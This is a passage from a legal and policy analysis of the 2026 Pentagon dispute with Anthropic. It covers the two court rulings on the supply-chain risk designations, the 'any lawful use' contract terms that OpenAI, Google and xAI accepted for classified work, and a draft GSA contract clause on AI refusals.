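The administration was not entirely united. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

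Meanwhile, other officials had been seeking access to Anthropic's newest technology. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed several agencies on the model, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to work together on Mythos. News reports around that time said NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the older ones. It is unclear whether the halt reported in October also applied to Mythos.

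The government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic in late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic says it has never offered a model without a usage policy, so the agencies that took Mythos presumably accepted some restrictions, even though the president had ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products.

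## Two courts on the supply-chain risk designations

Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic rested on different statutes, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the older statute. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by a 2–1 vote. The D.C. Circuit's ruling mattered more in practice, because either designation alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's most sensitive systems.

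### The two statutes

Congress enacted the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, as part of the NDAA for 2011, because it feared that a global market in information technology had exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power to other federal agencies as well. Hegseth used 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of that act. The legal publication Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either law, in September 2025.

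| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade its function | Any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation |
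| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice | Advance notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may postpone for an urgent national security interest |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems, including items that contractors supply for them | Information technology in an agency's supply chain, including its contractors' work; potentially all federal contracts |
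| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days of notice |

Section 3252 gives a supplier no hearing in advance, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be hostile foreigners without due process rights. Instead, it relies on checks inside the government. The secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they were inadequate. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

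Neither of Hegseth's designations kept Anthropic out of civilian agencies. Section 3252 does not authorize such an exclusion. FASCSA can apply more broadly, but the government had issued no FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The civilian agencies that dropped Claude were following the president's post.

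FASCSA cases go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, so that court was not reviewing Lin's decisions. The government appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the case on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### Judge Lin's order of August 27

Lin had to judge the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post on X, and the formal designation under section 3252. Anthropic said these acts were retaliation for its speech. To win that claim, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

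The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing how far a government should go in using frontier AI, and the Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. The government did not contest that its actions would discourage others. Lin relied on officials' own words to establish the motive. Hegseth had complained in a post of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memorandum as a reason for raising its risk level.

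The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers said that a silent refusal of the contract term would have created the same risk. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a risk, and that officials first spoke of a supply-chain risk after the argument had reached the press. She also noted that the government now feared secret changes to a future model, a danger that signing the new term would not have removed.

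This last point is awkward for the government, but Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that it could avoid the designation by accepting the term. His ultimatum is good evidence that the refusal mattered a great deal. The government also had to prove that a quiet refusal would have led to a public, government-wide ban, and the ultimatum is much weaker evidence of that.

Governments may react more freely to speech by their own employees and contractors than to speech by other people. Courts in these cases weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a permanent bar from all federal work and a boycott by private companies go well beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked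 whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

For its due process claim, Anthropic first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Damage to a company's reputation counts only if the company also loses a legal right, in this case the right to compete for government work. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. Under that decision, the government must notify a company before giving it such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a particular need for haste.

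Lin accepted that a designation without warning will often be constitutional under section 3252, for instance when the target is a foreign actor. But Anthropic is an American company, and she found no urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had time to exchange letters with Anthropic about any worry over future models. The exchange might also have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a mission, and the company could easily have explained that it had no means of doing so.

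Michael had also argued that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts and hacks. A company that openly argues about its terms is not subverting a system, and the government could not explain why Anthropic would go from arguing to sabotage. The government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose workings outsiders cannot inspect). Many defense suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update if they wished, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

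The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record discussed any, even the obvious one of changing suppliers in the ordinary way with the help Anthropic had offered. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion the statute requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office this work, but he did not say that the Pentagon had changed its regulation. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind or prompted Congress to act.

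Federal agencies must also give their real reasons for a decision, or a court may strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious". Lin concluded that the Pentagon had probably assembled its reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already announced. Michael's memorandum is dated one business day after the post on X. The Pentagon then changed its reasons in court. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. His "very close" email of March 4 was further evidence of a pretext, though Lin said she did not need it.

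The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and argued that his post therefore should not be read literally. Lin still treated the post as a binding order. Hegseth had declared it effective immediately and never withdrawn it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

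Lin also found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority when they cut Anthropic off. She ruled in favor of five other agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic lost outright on one claim, that the president had no power under the Constitution or any statute to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the order exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The loss made little difference to Anthropic because, on free speech and due process grounds, she blocked the agencies from carrying out the order.

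Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may still choose its supplier, and agencies may end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. If the Pentagon had simply canceled the $200 million agreement and bought from someone else, Anthropic would have had no basis for most of its case.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on, with evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more in contracts. On April 8 Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*) against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during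 a war. Lin had suspended the other designation two weeks earlier, so only the FASCSA exclusion remained in force.

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao were skeptical of Anthropic. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic then filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered everything. The court joined the two petitions.

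Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that a supply-chain risk must involve ill intent because Congress passed FASCSA to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas examined each word of the definition, reading "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Both quotations appear in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Neither meaning involves a motive. A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is controlling how the model works and denying those tasks to users.

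The majority had no doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble". But the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic also argued that it could not manipulate a model it could no longer reach, since it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That fairly describes how the Pentagon buys AI, since Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of release. But the Pentagon tests each version before installing it. Testing is much more likely to find a restriction the company has announced than one it has hidden, and the Pentagon could decline to install a version that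 refused too much.

The majority considered whether milder measures would have worked and accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break". The alternative was to examine every use of Claude by every prime contractor, which would have caused delay and expense.

Hegseth had cited an urgent national security interest to skip the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires. The majority held that any error in doing so was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, the company had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier one would have helped. That test is generous to the government, because Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on February 27, and an official who has done that is less likely to change course than one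 who has yet to decide. The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding the matter urgent enough for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later.

Anthropic's free speech claim failed on the question of cause. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department "deemed essential", not for favoring more regulation of AI. The Constitution therefore protects a supplier's public explanation of its refusal, but the government can still lawfully exclude the supplier for the refusal itself.

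Henderson's dissent deals only with the definition. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and she gave it a meaning that fits its neighbors: "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The history of the act supported her, she argued, because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". She concluded that FASCSA does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case has her saying that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the opposite of what she held.)

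The list's wording gives some support to both sides. Sabotage is hostile by nature, and Congress put "maliciously" into the next item. But "extract data" has no such qualifier, and a court may infer that Congress left malice out where it did not want to require it. The consequences of the majority's reading are a better reason to doubt it. Every software company arranges and controls what its product does, and nearly every license forbids something. Henderson observed that, under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

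### Where the rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, and the two rulings are compatible on the definitions. A company that acts openly may not be an adversary or subvert anything, but it can still "manipulate" its product in the neutral sense that the majority gave the word. This also explains why the courts treated model updates so differently. Lin had to consider whether Anthropic might secretly poison a future model, because the older statute requires subversion. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that Anthropic openly decides what each new version will do.

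Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for going to the press, while the D.C. majority concluded that the two sides had fallen out over a contract. The difference between the statutes cannot explain this disagreement about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts, Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasons for each.

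The rulings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings, which are hard to explain as purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's choice about its own supply chain, which a rejected contract term explains much better. Even so, the memorandum's complaints about Anthropic's public statements were part of the case for both designations, and only Lin gave them much weight.

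The courts also disagree about urgency. Lin saw no reason the Pentagon could not have heard from Anthropic first, while the D.C. majority accepted the need for speed. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could probably have waited a few weeks for Anthropic's reply, at least about the copies already in use. It had a somewhat better case for acting immediately on new purchases.

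The courts disagree about the missing notice partly because the facts before them differed. By September, the D.C. Circuit could point to a completed round of reconsideration under FASCSA. But its reasoning is hard to reconcile with its own August decision about Hesai, where it refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond "would have had no effect". Lin quoted that sentence when she rejected the government's harmless-error argument. A month later, the D.C. majority accepted a similar argument from the same department.

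Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and here too the courts applied different standards. Lin looked for some sign that Hegseth had considered alternatives and found only standard phrases. The D.C. majority, which had said that assessments of national security call for "more deference", accepted a practical reason for not using alternatives. Lin thought the section 3252 designation failed even under the most deferential review.

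### What an agency can do to the next supplier

The D.C. Circuit hears every challenge to an exclusion under section 4713, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's reading of FASCSA. The majority's reading therefore applies nationwide unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

Suppose a company trains its model to refuse to profile residents from purchased location records, and will not sign an "any lawful use" clause. The head of an agency that wants those profiles can now find that the company manipulates the model to deny a function, even if it announced the restriction openly. The agency can then exclude the model from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. If the agency claims urgency, it can hear the company's objections afterwards, and that later hearing will probably make up for the lack of advance notice.

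Proving its good faith would not help the maker in court. To win on free speech, it would have to show that the agency was reacting to its public statements and not to its refusal. Hegseth's posts gave Anthropic unusually good evidence of that, and it still lost in the D.C. Circuit. The next supplier would have less evidence if the official involved were more discreet.

The ruling leaves some limits on agencies in place. An agency still has to put the required findings in writing, and it cannot lawfully exclude a company just for criticizing the government. Nothing in the ruling allows an agency to forbid contractors' unrelated business with the supplier. The ruling's effect on restrictions that exist only in a contract is less certain. The majority could point to tasks that Claude itself had refused, but a model can still do work that only a contract term prohibits. Henderson understood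 the majority's reasoning to cover contract terms as well.

A supplier that stops selling, as Google did with Project Maven, has less to fear because it no longer has a product in the agency's systems. The designation power most threatens a company that wants to keep both the government's business and its own restrictions. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

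The effects may spread beyond the supplier. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, even though the designation does not require them to stop entirely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If it does, the public will hear less about which restrictions the government has rejected and may not learn when a supplier has conceded.

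### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its arguments. Anthropic says that the majority's reading of FASCSA gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility. It says that Hegseth bypassed the required notice with "a single conclusory sentence" about urgency, and that the court wrongly excused him. It also argues that the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions give alleged foreign terrorist organizations more protection than Anthropic received. On free speech, it cites Hegseth's public insults and Lin's finding of direct evidence that Anthropic's statements were a motive.

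The complaints about notice may be the most likely to interest the full court, because they rest on an apparent conflict among its own decisions, but they might also achieve the least. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and sent the matter back to the Pentagon without canceling the label. A similar result here could leave Claude excluded while Hegseth held a proper hearing. Anthropic needs to win on the meaning of "manipulate" to take the power away from the next secretary too.

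Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few requests for full-court review. When he wrote on November 20, the petition was still pending and the FASCSA designation was in force. If the full court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

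## What the companies that signed agreed to

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the classified systems the US military uses for its most sensitive work. By February 23, xAI had signed an agreement to put its model Grok on them for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A source in the same report said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI signed on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google followed on April 27.

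None of the three has published its full contract. OpenAI posted a few paragraphs, reporters have obtained some of Google's wording, and xAI has released nothing.

### The suppliers on classified networks

The Pentagon announced on May 1 that eight companies would deploy their technology on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then part of SpaceX), which had already signed, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. The only condition in the announcement is that the technology is for "lawful operational use". The eight companies are in different businesses. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon and Oracle mainly run clouds. Reflection, a startup, had not yet released any model publicly.

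In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no other details of the contracts. She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and whether any had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic in February.

The same suppliers also serve the Pentagon's unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil by the start of September.

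### OpenAI's February clauses

OpenAI says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic kept. But the contract language that OpenAI published on February 28 first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the later clauses narrow that permission very little.

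Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore has no effect where no such rule exists. Warren notes that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, so the clause depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI's third red line has the same weakness, because the contract bars the system from making high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities already require a human to approve them.

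Another sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as Directive 3000.09 already does.

The contract requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, its own directives and Executive Order 12333 when it handles private information for intelligence work. A president can rewrite that order. The contract also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which could allow any monitoring that has some legal constraint. It bars use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's use as a police force, and other laws permit it.

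Repeating the law in a contract can still be useful. If the Pentagon used the model illegally, it would also be breaching the contract, and OpenAI could withdraw without first persuading a court that it had a right to sue. OpenAI says it could end the agreement in that case but does not expect to need to.

The published text does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful, so the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and OpenAI could object only if it found out about the use. The only remedy OpenAI has described is terminating the contract.

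### Fixing the law at the time of signing

An "any lawful use" clause would restrict the government more if "lawful" meant lawful on the day of signing. A later Pentagon directive or act of Congress could then loosen the rules for other companies' models but not for those covered by the clause. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that use of its models must still meet those standards if the rules change.

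The published wording gives this claim little support. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) goes through the weapons paragraph clause by clause and argues, citing 150 years of Supreme Court decisions, that "lawful purposes" means lawful at the time the government uses the system.

Directive 3000.09 is the only authority the text cites in a particular version, the one dated January 25, 2023. That date appears in the sentence about testing, so OpenAI could reasonably insist on the old testing rules if the Pentagon relaxed them. The sentence about human control has no date and refers only to whatever "Department policy" requires. The statutes have years in their names, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those are the years Congress passed them, and lawyers ordinarily read such titles to include later amendments.

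OpenAI could have closed this gap by giving the date of every authority the contract cites and stating that later changes to them would not widen the permitted uses. An unpublished part of the contract may do this.

### The surveillance amendment

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. Critics soon noticed that the surveillance clause covered only "private information". That would have left out location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and told OpenAI's employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

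On March 2 OpenAI published two new sentences. The first, which begins "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

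The amendment may forbid something the law allows. On the better reading, a ministry could not use this model to build profiles of residents from purchased location records, even where the law permits it. A skeptic can read "consistent with applicable laws" as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But the government can lawfully buy much of this data, so the mention of purchased records would then have almost no effect.

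The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. Tech Policy Press asks how they apply to incidental collection, which is the gathering of information about people who are not the target. Suppose an analyst has the model search a bulk file of Americans' phone locations for a suspected foreign agent. The model processes the movements of everyone in the file, but the analyst can say that only the suspect was deliberately tracked.

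The second sentence also depends on how the department interprets its own words, and intelligence agencies have used ordinary words in unusual ways before. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says they used "collecting" to mean searching a database, not building one. A director of national intelligence could therefore deny under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans.

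The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the deal Michael was reportedly offering Anthropic three days earlier, which required the company to allow analysis of purchased data about Americans. Pentagon officials may have changed their minds because of the backlash, or they may think the new wording still permits the analysis they want. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which fits either explanation.

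OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the company's services without a new agreement. This commitment goes beyond existing law, and a breach would be easier to recognize because it depends on who the user is. The commitment meets the definition of an outside limit as long as OpenAI can refuse the new agreement.

The two sides had not formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it, and no signed copy is public. In July Warren was still asking whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

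### The cloud, the filters and the staff

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on its "safety stack", the training and filters that can stop a model from carrying out a request. It says it keeps control of that stack. A clause that permits all lawful uses lets the Pentagon ask for any of them, but it does not necessarily oblige the supplier to provide a model that will comply. A trained refusal or a filter could therefore block a lawful task without breaching the clause.

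The Pentagon has tried to close that gap. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, so even on its account the Pentagon asked for it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that. A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

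A military model has to refuse less than a consumer one. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off", but that would still be true if it relaxed many refusals. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards.

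Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, these filters also carry a legal risk, because the Pentagon might treat them as manipulation. It could hardly claim to be surprised by filters it had agreed to, but that agreement may not protect the companies, because the Pentagon had also agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

The cloud restriction keeps OpenAI's models off "edge devices", which are machines such as drones that run the software themselves. OpenAI argues that this deployment cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. The restriction probably limits the Pentagon little today. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current large language models are too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. The restriction would matter more if smaller models became good enough.

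A model that runs in the cloud can still help choose targets. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran. The military can do that work in a data center and pass the results to a crew or a weapon. The cloud restriction helps most with monitoring, because OpenAI says it lets the company run its own classifiers and verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable way to monitor Claude Gov.

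OpenAI also says engineers, safety researchers and alignment researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". The contract describes the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system. They might notice a forbidden use, but OpenAI has not said they can stop one. Their clearances would limit what they could tell colleagues or the public.

OpenAI replies to its critics that these layers together protect its red lines better than a usage policy could, and that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified deployment, including Anthropic's. It may be right about enforcement, but The Intercept (2026) objected in March that the company had released only snippets of the agreement, so the public had to take its word. In September an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement allowed "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.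 The clause OpenAI published is narrower, so either the spokesman overstated the restriction or a stronger clause remains secret.

### Google and xAI

Google's deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". The Decoder reports that Google called it an extension of a November agreement. Employees learned of the signing from news stories.

Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Google's AI for autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, unless people oversee and control it appropriately. The contract mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, points out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The wording on human oversight could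 also permit mass surveillance if a person supervised it. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock interprets this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. If Bullock is right, Google has given up the main way a supplier can still limit use under an "any lawful use" clause.

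| | The two limits Anthropic kept | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight |
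| Company's control during use | None over Claude Gov after delivery | Runs and updates its own filters, by its own account | Must adjust safety settings on request |

Anthropic's wording restricted the Pentagon most, but the company could not see or stop a breach. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and says it kept better technical control. Google's terms are weak in both wording and technical control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the company's assurances.

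Google says it remains committed to the "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a statement to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, it called access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms a "responsible approach". Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

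Little is public about xAI's terms beyond the "all lawful use" standard. The documents The Intercept obtained on xAI and Google have no "System Oversight" section like the one in OpenAI's amendment. This is weak evidence that the two companies' classified deals lack one, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release those deals.

Google and OpenAI have also limited their military work by not bidding for some of it. On the day Google confirmed its classified deal, Bloomberg reported that the company had dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest, according to The Next Web. In a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that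 xAI also bid in that contest.

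## The purchasing clause for civilian agencies

The Pentagon negotiated its "any lawful use" terms with one supplier at a time, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for civilian agencies, tried to get similar terms from all its AI suppliers at once. On March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA published a draft contract clause (552.239-7001). It would have let agencies use AI bought through GSA "for any lawful Government purpose". Suppliers objected, GSA dropped that language in June, and a narrower clause took effect in October.

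### How a standard clause reaches thousands of contracts

GSA's catalog, formally the Multiple Award Schedule, is a set of standing contracts that share standard clauses. To change the clauses, GSA issues a "refresh" for new contracts and a "mass modification" that asks every existing contractor to accept the same change. Contractors get 60 days to accept, and GSA often refuses requests for exceptions, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A company that declines risks its place in the catalog.

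The clause binds contractors through the contracts they sign, without a vote in Congress. GSA can also put off formal rulemaking by issuing a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulation for a category of contracts. Tillipman (2026) notes in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that agencies spend tens of billions of dollars a year through GSA's government-wide contracts, and she expects other agencies to copy the clause.

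### The draft of March 6

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract. A contractor that disabled a service to enforce its usage policy, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, would have broken the contract unless the government's use was illegal.

The draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's maker. GSA did not define the phrase, but it would presumably cover a usage policy. The one exception was that no one had to retrain a model or alter its weights. On the most natural reading, a supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests but could have kept a refusal trained into the model. The ban would therefore have had little effect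 on a model like Claude Gov, where training was the only safeguard that could stop a task, and much more effect on the kind of filters OpenAI says it runs for the Pentagon.

The clause overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, including those of a "Service Provider", a company that supplies, operates or licenses the AI but is not a party to the contract. The contract could not bind such a company directly, so GSA made the contractor responsible for the model maker's compliance. A reseller whose license from the model maker prohibited some lawful use might therefore have had to break either that license or its government contract.

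GSA left some room for supplier limits. An agency and a contractor could agree to revise the license and the refusal ban for a particular order, so an agency that was content with a usage policy could have restored it. The draft also used the definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

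The draft also required "eyes off" handling of government data. A supplier's staff could look at prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government had to be able to see any such access. Agencies have good reason to want this, but it would have made usage policies harder to enforce.

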